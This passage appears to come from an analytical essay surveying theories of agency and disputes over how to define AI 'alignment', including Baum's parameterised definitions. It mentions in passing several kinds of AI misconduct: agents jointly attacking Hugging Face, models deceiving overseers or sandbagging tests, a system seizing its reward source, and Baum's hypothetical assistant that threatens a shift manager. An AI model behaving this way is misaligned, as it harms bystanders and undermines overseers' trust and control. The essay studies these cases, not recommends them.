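where π_b is the policy the theory recommends to an agent with bound b, π* is the best policy, and U is expected utility.

Suppose a drone has 100 possible landing spots but time to inspect only b of them. Under one theory, it should inspect spots at random. Under another, it should start with the nearest. In both cases it uses the best spot it finds. With b = 100, both theories lead it to the best spot overall. With b = 10, the first does so one time in ten, while the second does so if and only if that spot is among the ten nearest. Both theories satisfy the condition, so we can't use it to decide which is right for a drone that is short of time.

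A third theory might tell the drone to inspect at random on Mondays and start with the nearest spot on other days. This patchwork also satisfies the condition. The condition does exclude some theories, such as one that tells the drone never to inspect more than ten spots however much time it has. But it can't show that an elegant theory exists, because inelegant ones can satisfy it too. The essay's author made the same logical point, that the argument constrains a clean theory of bounded agents if there is one. The other commenter said that the argument was meant only to show that relations of this kind occur outside physics, and that the real disagreement was about prior expectations.

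An ideal theory of agents with unlimited time and computing power also leaves out much of what a theory of bounded agents should explain. A drone with unlimited time never has to decide when to stop inspecting or which spots to ignore, so the ideal theory doesn't cover those decisions. Researchers would also have to agree on the ideal theory first, and active inference and expected utility can lead to different actions even when calculations are exact. Both give the same exact beliefs, but that doesn't determine which simpler set of beliefs an agent with less computing power should use.

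### Whether safety requires a general theory

Even if a general theory exists, developers may not need it. According to the essay, people can write programs that they can verify, although they can't verify arbitrary programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely write programs they can prove will stop. Similarly, developers might come to understand one particular agent very well without a theory that covers all agents.

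tsvibt's answer concerns agents that change themselves. A developer might verify a property that the agent later removes, and tsvibt doubts that anyone could predict which properties will last without understanding minds in general. He would build the core of a theory from the features that a mind converges on over time, that determine its ultimate effects and that survive its changes to itself. The author still thinks it a strategic mistake to study what a mind is when the immediate question is what trust is.

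The comparison with programs seems to favour tsvibt for current systems. Developers train neural networks instead of writing them part by part, so they are closer to someone handed an arbitrary program than to someone who wrote a program to verify it. The author's approach would work better if developers could build useful agents more transparently.

### Whether agency is one thing

A single theory of agency also requires agency to be a single kind of thing. *agency is not a natural kind* compares agency with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. For Parfit, whether somebody is the same person as ten years ago consists only in more basic facts, such as how their memories and character are connected. "Same person" summarises those facts well in daily life but can fail in strange cases, such as one person splitting into two. "Agent" may similarly summarise facts about how a system processes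 information, models itself and maintains its boundary. This summary works well for humans but could mislead us about AI.

One commenter asked what counts as a natural kind and suggested, following Quine, that a concept qualifies if it is useful within our scientific framework. By that standard, agency would do as well as many concepts in biology. The essay's author wanted a natural kind to have a clear boundary, or to be a clear property that things have to some extent, but conceded that the concept of a natural kind might not meet this standard either. Another commenter argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that move, sense and manipulate things. But evolution produces creatures with a loose bundle of inherited and learned habits rather than a neat utility function.

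The wrong theory of agency could do harm before anyone refutes it. In a story from the essay, the physicist Leo Szilard advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful because it made them careful, and it had no effect on the uranium. But if developers describe AI systems as relentless pursuers of goals, that description may get into the training data or shape the training methods, and help make the systems behave that way.

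*We are confused about agency* also doubts that "agent" has a sharp definition, and treats agents as an empirical cluster of things that learn and plan in order to steer towards narrow targets. When asked about a list of examples, its author counted a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon (the company) as agents, but not evolution. The author considered a thermostat a very weak agent or not one at all, and found it sometimes useful to call the United Kingdom an agent. Another commenter set the harder test of showing on theoretical grounds that physics isn't an agent that optimises for a quantity called action. (Physicists can state many laws of motion by requiring this quantity to be as small as possible.) Someone who uses the cluster can reply that physics doesn't learn or plan, but this doesn't explain why learning and planning should matter.

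More agreement may be possible about where an agent ends. One commenter claimed that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in our descriptions. Another replied that the bonds within a chair are stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and that far more information flows within a person's brain than between two people exchanging comments. These differences are measurable, so an observer can use them to draw a boundary even if, as Abel and colleagues argue, no particular boundary is required. A theory that starts with individuals may still be incomplete. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

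### Profiles instead of a definition

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, avoid the question of what an agent really is. They point out that people introduce the concept for different purposes, and propose describing each system by how far it has each of seven capacities. This is how their list might apply to a thermostat and a delivery drone:

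| Capacity | What it involves | Thermostat | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, its own state and its options | One temperature | A map, a camera image and a battery level |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using resources to pursue them | Barely | Tries to reach the marked address |
| Expectation | Assigning expected values to its options | None | Scores each landing spot |
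| Decision-making | Selecting and starting an action | A fixed rule for on and off | Picks the spot with the best score |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Carrying out a series of actions over time | None | Plots a route and follows it |
| Learning | Revising expectations that turn out wrong | None | Only if it corrects its map |
| Autonomy | Doing these things without outside control | Yes, for the little it does | Yes, once it has taken off |

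Each of the seven capacities comes in degrees, so a system can be represented as a point in a seven-dimensional space, and clusters of points may correspond to types of agent. Chai and Railton's examples of systems with low levels of these capacities include a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner. The larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on or off depending on how much dust there is. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information or internal resources to get anywhere.

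Describing a system by a profile of its capacities explains some of the disagreement between the three tests for agents. Kenton and colleagues' causal test depends on something close to learning, while MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness. A system can score high on one and low on the other, and we don't have to combine the results into a single verdict on whether it is an agent. A profile also lets people focus on the capacities that matter for their work. For example, Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, which have no unified mind but can pursue goals, follow or break norms, and respond to incentives.

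But they offer no way to measure the seven capacities, and their list relies on the words that frameworks are supposed to define. "Expectation" combines representations with goals to give expected values, which is the usual picture of beliefs, utilities and choice. They also call the capacities a "functional kind", because the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. So although they don't look for a canonical definition, their account has a common structure that a more general theory might explain.

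### Using rival theories together

Leventov (2023), in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, treats scientific theories as tools. He thinks every theory is wrong but most are useful, even within one discipline. He therefore recommends that researchers apply all the competing theories to a proposed AI design and see what each predicts. If the existing theories together let researchers understand a system well enough to predict and control it, they don't need a new one.

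In a follow-up, Leventov applied this to human values. He argues that people are too complex for any model with far fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) to capture everything they value. A model simple enough to compute with will therefore miss something, and one as complex as a person, such as a full simulation of a brain, might itself suffer. One theory might capture 90 per cent of what matters, a second might raise this to 95 and a third to 97, though he stresses that these figures are made up. He would back no more than about five to seven established theories, because he thinks it very unlikely that they would all miss the same thing.

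Leventov's argument against single models also applies to the portfolio. Seven compact theories with a fixed rule for combining them make one compact model, which still has far fewer degrees of freedom than a person. Leventov can accept this, since he claims only that more theories cover more of what matters. But the gain depends on whether the theories fail in different places. If three theories each miss a tenth of what matters and their failures are independent, together they miss only a thousandth of it, but if they all assume that people's preferences are stable, they may all miss the same tenth.

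The theories can also conflict. In the office building, when the night was about to end, the cat went to the lobby under expected utility and to the east wing under active inference, and a compromise would leave it in the corridor. An inspector could avoid some conflicts by approving only designs that are acceptable under every theory. The inspector wouldn't need to know which theory is right, and the rule suits Leventov's idea of adding assurances until everyone with a stake in the system is satisfied. But if each of three theories wrongly rules out a tenth of safe designs, again independently, the inspector will reject 27 per cent of them. The rule also fails when a system has to act and no option is acceptable under every theory, as might happen with a drone whose battery is nearly flat.

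A commenter worried that two friendly AIs with different theories of human values would see each other as enemies and go to war. Leventov replied that their predictions would mostly agree, differing only in obscure cases, such as trolley problems, or very far in the future. He is right about the average case, because if each AI is wrong about 2 per cent of cases, they can disagree about at most 4 per cent. But an AI that searches hard for the best option doesn't encounter a typical sample of cases. The drone that looked for the greenest patch kept landing on the same artificial football pitch, and many of the cases a powerful optimiser encounters might likewise come from the disputed 4 per cent.

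So someone needs a rule for choosing between theories, and whether that rule would be a meta-theory depends on what it says. Some of Leventov's criteria concern how many people work on a theory and whether leading AI scientists would find it convincing. These may help researchers decide where to put their effort, but they can't determine which theory is right about the cat. He also proposes arranging theories in a graph that connects general theories of cognition to more specific ones about brains or neural networks. Researchers would check each connection for contradictions, and evidence for one theory would then support its neighbours. Many of the connections were missing when he wrote. A finished graph would do much of what a meta-theory is for, because it would show how the theories relate and where they conflict.

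A meta-theory needn't unify the theories it covers. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, but they know to use the first for planets and the second for atoms. They get stuck where they need both, as at the centre of a black hole. Safety researchers could work the same way if they knew where each of their theories held. But an AI much more capable than any existing system might fall outside the range where any of those theories has been tested.

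### What would count as evidence

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between three researchers, one participant says that agency seems like it should have a nice mathematical formalism. Few people have spent much time looking for one, so there isn't yet much evidence against one. Another participant wants many perspectives, because every theory ignores some details and nobody knows in advance which are safe to ignore. These views are compatible, since researchers could use many perspectives to find a single theory.

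How much a failed search counts against a general theory of agency depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that such a theory exists. If the work so far had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it, failure should lower their estimate to 44 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. tsvibt says he searched several fields for the concepts he needed and found few of them, but he takes this as a sign that the understanding is missing, not that it is impossible.

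The best evidence for a single theory would be a successful prediction about a kind of agent the theory wasn't written to describe. For example, a theory developed for single language models might predict when hundreds of AI agents will take up a goal from one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Proofs that separately invented definitions are equivalent would also be evidence, as similar proofs were for Turing's definition of an effective method. So would more theorems like the one by Richens and colleagues, which applies to any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its mechanism. If Chai and Railton's seven capacities nearly always developed together in both animals and machines, this would suggest a common cause.

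Pluralists would gain support if developers could easily build some capacities without others, such as excellent planners that never learn or learners with no goals. They would also gain support if researchers had to add an exception to the general theory for each new kind of agent, while specialised theories went on predicting well within known limits. A proof that no single efficient method of reasoning does well across the range of environments we care about would be even stronger evidence. The essay contains intuitions of this kind from theoretical computer science, but no theorem about agents.

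## Whether definitions can settle disagreements about values and alignment

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that summarises the news. An engineer calls it aligned because it follows its users' instructions in 98 per cent of tests. A sociologist says it isn't aligned, because people who use it end up with more one-sided opinions. A third person, who worries about future systems escaping human control, thinks we can learn very little about alignment from those tests. A shared definition of "aligned" would ensure that all three mean the same thing by the word. But it would end their argument only if they disagree solely about the word's meaning, and they may also disagree about the facts or about what matters most.

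### Dropping the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal. He counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He begins with a case from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two senses they have nothing left to argue about.

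His test is to ban the expression and ask the parties to restate their disagreement in other words. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and settling it would help to settle the original argument, the dispute was about more than words. Here is how the chatbot argument might go without the word "aligned":

| Restated claim | Who disagrees | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It follows instructions in 98 per cent of tests | Nobody | Nothing to settle |
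| It makes its users' opinions more one-sided | The engineer doubts it | A study of users |
| A more capable version might hide what it is aiming at | The engineer and the sociologist find this far-fetched | Experiments, in part |
| The company should withdraw it until its effect on opinions is fixed | The engineer, since users like it | Not facts alone |

Part of the argument was verbal, because the engineer was using "aligned" to mean something nobody denied. The second and third claims are about facts. The fourth is partly about what matters, and the test works differently there because the parties may have no simpler words to replace "should". Chalmers argues that some concepts are too basic to restate, and the moral "ought" is a plausible example. Two people may therefore really disagree about what the company ought to do, even if they can't rephrase their disagreement.

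Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Mistaking a substantive dispute for a verbal one can therefore end it before it is resolved. An engineer who told the other two that they were "just using the word differently" would be right about the first claim but would also dismiss the other three.

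Verbal questions can have practical consequences. Chalmers's examples include "murder" in court and "torture" in politics, where applying the word to an act changes how people treat it. Calling a model "aligned" can similarly affect a buyer's choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, and that nobody had independently evaluated this claim.

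### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*, meaning that people will never stop disputing their proper use and can reasonably go on doing so. People use these concepts to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they weigh differently. One person thinks democracy is mainly about elections, another about equality. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie also required that the rival uses descend from a common model, such as a long democratic tradition, which all sides admire and claim to continue.

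"Aligned" meets most of these conditions, since it is a term of praise that covers several things, which people weigh differently. But its rival uses have no common example, because nobody has built an advanced AI system that all sides recognise as aligned. Its history also fits poorly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research around 2016 on controlling very advanced AI. Other researchers later adopted it for different problems. This looks more like one word acquiring several meanings than a long contest over a single idea, and separate labels can fix the ambiguity. Gallie's account suits "harm", "fairness" and "a good life" better. People use these words when they specify what a system should be aligned with, so the contest may continue after they agree on separate labels for "alignment".

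### Three concepts of alignment

Jha and colleagues ask two questions of any definition of alignment: what is being aligned, and with what? They find three common answers.

| Concept | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The behaviour of a system on tasks they can measure | What its developers intend |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its social setting | An outside standard of what is good for society |
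| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very advanced system optimises for | Targets that don't lead it to take control from people |

The engineer, the sociologist and the third critic each hold one of these concepts, so they can judge the same system differently even when it works as planned. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if it also makes people addicted or polarised.

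The paper's main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Suppose the company finds a way to make its chatbot invent fewer facts. The engineer is pleased because the product works better, and the sociologist is pleased because it spreads less misinformation. But the third critic may object because the fix also makes the system more competent. A model with a better grasp of the facts, including facts about its own situation, might be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming in tests. To this critic, the improvement is unwelcome unless it comes with specific safeguards.

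The three disagree about more than words, because they would still argue over whether to release the fix even if nobody could use the word "aligned". Their disagreement depends on how much reducing hallucination increases the abilities a scheming system would need. Jha and colleagues leave this factual question open and suggest measuring the effect. Until someone does, the example shows how the priorities could conflict, but not whether they do.

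They also consider the objection that one broad concept of alignment could include all three. They reply that the concepts are incompatible, like "red all over" and "green all over", because a step towards one can be a step away from another. That comparison is too strong, because nothing can be both red and green all over, but a chatbot could follow instructions, do no social harm and have no tendency to take control. Only some of the steps conflict, just as a delivery drone may have to give up speed to fly quietly. A single ideal could cover speed and quietness if people agreed how much of one to give up for the other. The three critics have not agreed how to weigh more reliable answers now against a lower chance of disaster later.

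Jha and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the dispute isn't purely about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give the risk a low priority probably think it unlikely. A definition can't change their minds about how likely it is, but evidence such as the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face can.

A milder objection is that the three priorities rarely conflict in practice. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, for example, may serve all of them. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects serve several priorities, but they find the objection implausible. They say that anyone who claims the priorities broadly fit together has to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in print. They also think that even shared projects can go wrong when people mean different things by alignment. This problem is verbal, so a definition would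 solve it. For example, an auditor told to check "alignment" might test a model for demographic bias when the regulator wanted to know whether it could copy itself onto other computers. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but its discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between such cases.

### Definitions that hide commitments

Javier Gomez-Lavin calls a word a *dirty concept* when it carries philosophical assumptions its users haven't stated. His example from cognitive science is *working memory*. If researchers silently assume that working memory involves the will, the term expands to cover all of thinking and no longer identifies a specific mechanism. He finds that papers often use the broad sense in the abstract and introduction, then measure something much narrower. AI safety researchers who took up his idea see the same pattern in their field's use of *agent*.

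Abandoning such words would remove the confusion but also lose useful concepts. Gomez-Lavin would rather search a wide range of articles and record all the definitions that researchers use in practice. He calls this "productive pessimism" because it assumes that people will go on using these words in several senses.

Smart and colleagues similarly examined how alignment research uses the term *values*. They started with four influential papers on training models with human preferences or feedback, collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and read the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent didn't specify whose values they were discussing. They argue that anyone who trains a model to satisfy preferences is committed to treating values as individual,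 unchanging and measurable on one scale, whether or not they say so.

The figure of 82 per cent partly reflects how the papers were chosen. Work that cites four papers on preferences and feedback is likely to be about preferences, so the figure describes that literature and not all alignment research. The survey also shows how hard it is to identify an unstated commitment. Two people read each paper. They agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as measurable, 75 per cent on whether it defined value at all, and only 54 per cent on whether it assumed one ultimate value or several. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for each of the last two questions. The survey doesn't claim to be objective, and a catalogue of dirty concepts would probably involve many similar judgement calls.

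These results are stronger evidence against leaving terms undefined than against defining them. If a researcher writes "*values* are the choices our raters made between pairs of answers", a critic can immediately object that people have values they never express in such choices. The readers in the survey had to guess what terms meant because most authors had not defined them.

### Suggestive names

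An exact definition can still mislead people if the term it defines is suggestive. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then felt they had made progress on understanding. He advised them to use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Replacing "belief" with "umbrella" in a set of axioms applies the same method, and it made no difference to the consistency check.

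Alex Turner, in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), applies McDermott's advice to AI safety. One of the essay's targets is *reward*. The word refers to a number used in training, but it suggests something the system enjoys and will try to get more of. Consider this argument:

1. Training rewards the system for certain behaviour.
2. So the system will come to want reward.
3. So a very capable system will seize control of whatever gives out the reward.

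Without the name, the first step becomes "training strengthens whatever computations came before a high number". It no longer seems obvious that the system will pursue the number. It might instead pursue something that went along with the number in training, like the drone that learned to put pizzas on orange things.

Turner goes further, claiming that the case for expecting AI accidents rests largely on "subtle word games". One commenter agreed that the names are suggestive but said that good versions of the case don't rely on them. Turner replied that one such version relies heavily on the word "reward", and that singling out particular guesses about a system's long-term goals is harder to justify without it. The commenter disagreed, saying that the argument works just as well with "reward" replaced by "whatever led to reinforcement during training".

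The replacement test is the right one, but an argument can pass it in two ways: its steps can still follow, or its premises can still seem likely. The commenter seems right that careful authors present the pursuit of reward as one possibility, and that their reasoning survives the change of wording. But Turner's point is about how probable that possibility seems, and a name can distort that judgment in ways that checking the logic won't reveal.

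Another commenter preferred policing arguments to policing language, and said that someone who uses "expectation" for a weighted average shouldn't have to prove each time that they aren't imagining a machine with hopes. Turner replied that the judgements about language came from conversations in which people made mistakes that matched their words, and estimated that such word games had wasted about 3,000 hours of Turner's time. A shared ontology can save newcomers some of this time by putting a neutral paraphrase next to each suggestive name, while experienced researchers can keep saying "reward".

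### When ambiguity pays

These confusions can arise without anyone intending them, but some people benefit from them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, distinguish the innocent flexibility of ordinary words from *strategic polysemy*, in which a word's multiple meanings work to the speaker's advantage. They are most concerned about *glosslighting*, in which a speaker uses a familiar word, such as "reasoning" or "agent", in a way that evokes its everyday meaning, then retreats to a narrow technical definition when challenged. In one of their examples, researchers left open whether a neural network was "actually" reasoning, but announced in their paper's title that their method elicits reasoning.

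"Alignment" fits the pattern too. To the public it suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while in technical work it often means a good score on some proxy, such as a model of raters' preferences. LaCroix and colleagues hold speakers responsible for the misunderstanding, even those who aren't dishonest, because it is foreseeable and because investors, journalists and funders reward the more exciting interpretation.

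This is a problem for anyone who hopes that definitions will help, because glosslighting depends on having a technical definition to fall back on. A company could advertise an "aligned" assistant and cite a published framework only when somebody complained. Strawson objected to Carnap that a new definition changes the subject. In glosslighting, as LaCroix and colleagues observe, the speaker exploits the old meaning and the new one together.

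They don't think scare quotes and footnotes are enough, and want researchers to choose plain technical terms from the start. Another option is to put the definition inside the claim. When OpenAI researchers described how they had trained an early instruction-following model, they wrote that the method aligned it with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. An advertisement that promised "aligned with the preferences of our raters" would be less exciting, but it would make no broader claim that the company might later have to retreat from.

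Plain language can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other programs and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. This accurately describes how such systems run, but someone who described the agents that attacked Hugging Face only as loops would leave out that they were working towards a common goal, which is what a defender most needs to know. Their paper also relies mainly on examples, so it doesn't establish how often audiences take the everyday meaning literally.

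### Vague boundaries

Some disagreements remain when everyone speaks plainly and means the same thing. Suppose a town agrees that drones must keep a safe distance from people. Five centimetres is too close and 50 metres is plenty, but no obvious point in between separates safe from unsafe. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't remove this kind of vagueness from words like "safe". They connect three philosophical views of vagueness with three ways of responding to it:

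| View | What it implies for the safe distance | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact limit exists, though we may not know it | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | The world gives no objective reason to prefer one limit to another | Let people refuse the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | The limit is wherever a community of speakers puts it | Adjust the system until different groups get fair outcomes |

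Dobbe and colleagues think each response is incomplete. Observing behaviour won't work where people's choices are hard to observe or watching them is intrusive. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it may not lead to a better one. Someone still has to decide which meaning of "fair" a fairness measure should use. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to keep consulting the people a system affects, and to treat dissent as evidence that the system's specification needs work.

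The connections in the table are looser than they look. Someone could believe in an exact limit and still let residents refuse the drones. Vagueness alone also doesn't have to prevent a useful definition. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour isn't suddenly dangerous, but a speed limit of 50 still works because drivers accept that somebody had to pick a number.

Cases are harder when the options are *on a par*, a term Dobbe and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Such options matter to a similar degree, but they aren't equal and neither is better. A drone with no preference between a quiet route and a fast one can simply adopt a rate for trading quiet against speed. In a town, one person hears the noise and another waits for the medicine, so choosing the rate is political. A formal specification can include the rate, but someone needs the authority to set it.

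### Whether people would agree in the end

Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress* (2025), doubt that these choices are temporary or that people would agree about values if they knew more and reasoned better. They point out that deep disagreements have persisted throughout history despite intellectual progress, and attribute this to differences in interests, experience and ways of life that aren't errors. They compare progress to sewing a quilt out of patches that don't match, because on their view people make progress by working out ways to live together and don't need to discover a single true picture.

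No society has ever consisted of fully informed and perfectly rational people, so the historical argument can't show what such people would conclude. But developers have to choose rules for the people who exist, and for that purpose the persistence of disagreement is enough evidence.

"Aligned" would still be ambiguous even if everyone agreed about morality. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot goes to build wells instead, because the theory says it should help those in greatest need before it runs errands for comfortable families. The family accepts the theory but also wants a robot that does the shopping, and the law and good manners may impose further requirements.

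### Disagreement as a parameter

Baum's solution is to define alignment relative to an *aim*, such as safety, ethics, legality or a user's intentions, and a *standard* for that aim, rather than as a single property. Utilitarianism is one standard for ethics, and a country's traffic law could be one for legality. The greater the proportion of a system's behaviour that is consistent with the standard across the relevant situations, the more aligned the system is.

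One also has to specify the *scope* (either the outcome or how the system achieved it) and the *constituency* (the people whose standards count). In Baum's example, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table for his anniversary, and Adam gets it by threatening the shift manager.

| Aim | Constituency | Scope | Is Adam aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's intentions | Peter | Outcome | Yes, he has his table |
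| Peter's intentions | Peter | Execution | Only if he approves of the threat |
| What people would prefer | Everyone who wanted a table | Outcome | Perhaps not |
| Ethics | Society | Execution | No |

A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can use the same definition with different standards, and each can check the other's results. Two people who give different answers about Adam can find out whether they chose different rows or disagree about the same one. This is the best reply to the claim that a shared framework must suppress disagreement, but it works only if the parameters are neutral, and in several places they aren't.

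Baum calls a system safe if it doesn't cause harm by malfunctioning in the situations it was meant for. By this definition, an AI system that terrorists built to attack power stations could be safe, because it works as intended. Baum accepts this, arguing that a definition of safety shouldn't depend on whether the purpose is good. Separating safety from purpose is useful to engineers, but a regulator who certified the terrorists' system as "safe" would mislead the public, and many people would say that Baum had taken a side about what the word should mean.

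The definition of ethical alignment covers both outcomes and execution, and it requires a collective point of view. People who think ethics is ultimately a matter of individual conscience can describe a system that follows one person's conscience, but they can't call it ethically aligned under this definition. Baum also treats an AI system as a tool that belongs to a human, and expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. If Ward is right that an AI system could become a person, its own standards might deserve to count alongside those of the other constituencies.

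Measuring alignment as the proportion of behaviour consistent with a standard also involves a less visible choice, which is to count every violation equally. Suppose the standard is a town's flying rules, and two drones make 1,000 deliveries each. The first breaks the rules once, by landing on a highway and killing a driver. The second breaks them ten times, by drifting a few centimetres over a garden fence. The first drone is consistent with the rules 99.9 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent, so the drone that killed someone counts as better aligned. The standard can't correct this, because it only sorts behaviour into consistent and inconsistent. Anyone who thinks one death outweighs any number of crossed fences therefore disagrees with the formula itself, rather than with the choice of standard.

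The taxonomy also lacks a parameter for what is being aligned, the other question Jha and colleagues ask. Baum's definitions apply to the behaviour of a single artificial agent, but the sociologist may be worried about the combined effect of fifty news chatbots that are each harmless on their own.

Someone could repair all of these by weighting violations by severity, letting the object be a group of systems and its users, and adding AI systems to the possible constituencies. Each repair would show that the previous version had left out a view, and nobody can prove that a list of parameters is complete. But these choices are easy to criticise because Baum wrote them down, whereas Smart and colleagues' readers often couldn't agree on what a paper assumed.

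Even a complete list would not settle some arguments. Suppose the engineer and the sociologist agree that withdrawing the chatbot is right by standard A and wrong by standard B. The two statements are consistent, just as a database can record without contradiction that Alice supports a ban on night flights and Bob opposes it. The engineer and the sociologist can still disagree about whether to withdraw the chatbot, because knowing what each standard implies doesn't tell them which one to act on.

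Baum thinks a fair public process is a promising way to decide such questions. One premise of the usual argument for this, as he sets it out, is that we should avoid imposing values on people, which is itself a value. Many people who disagree about the chatbot may share it, but someone who believes that the correct morality should prevail, whatever a vote decides, will reject the process as well as its result.
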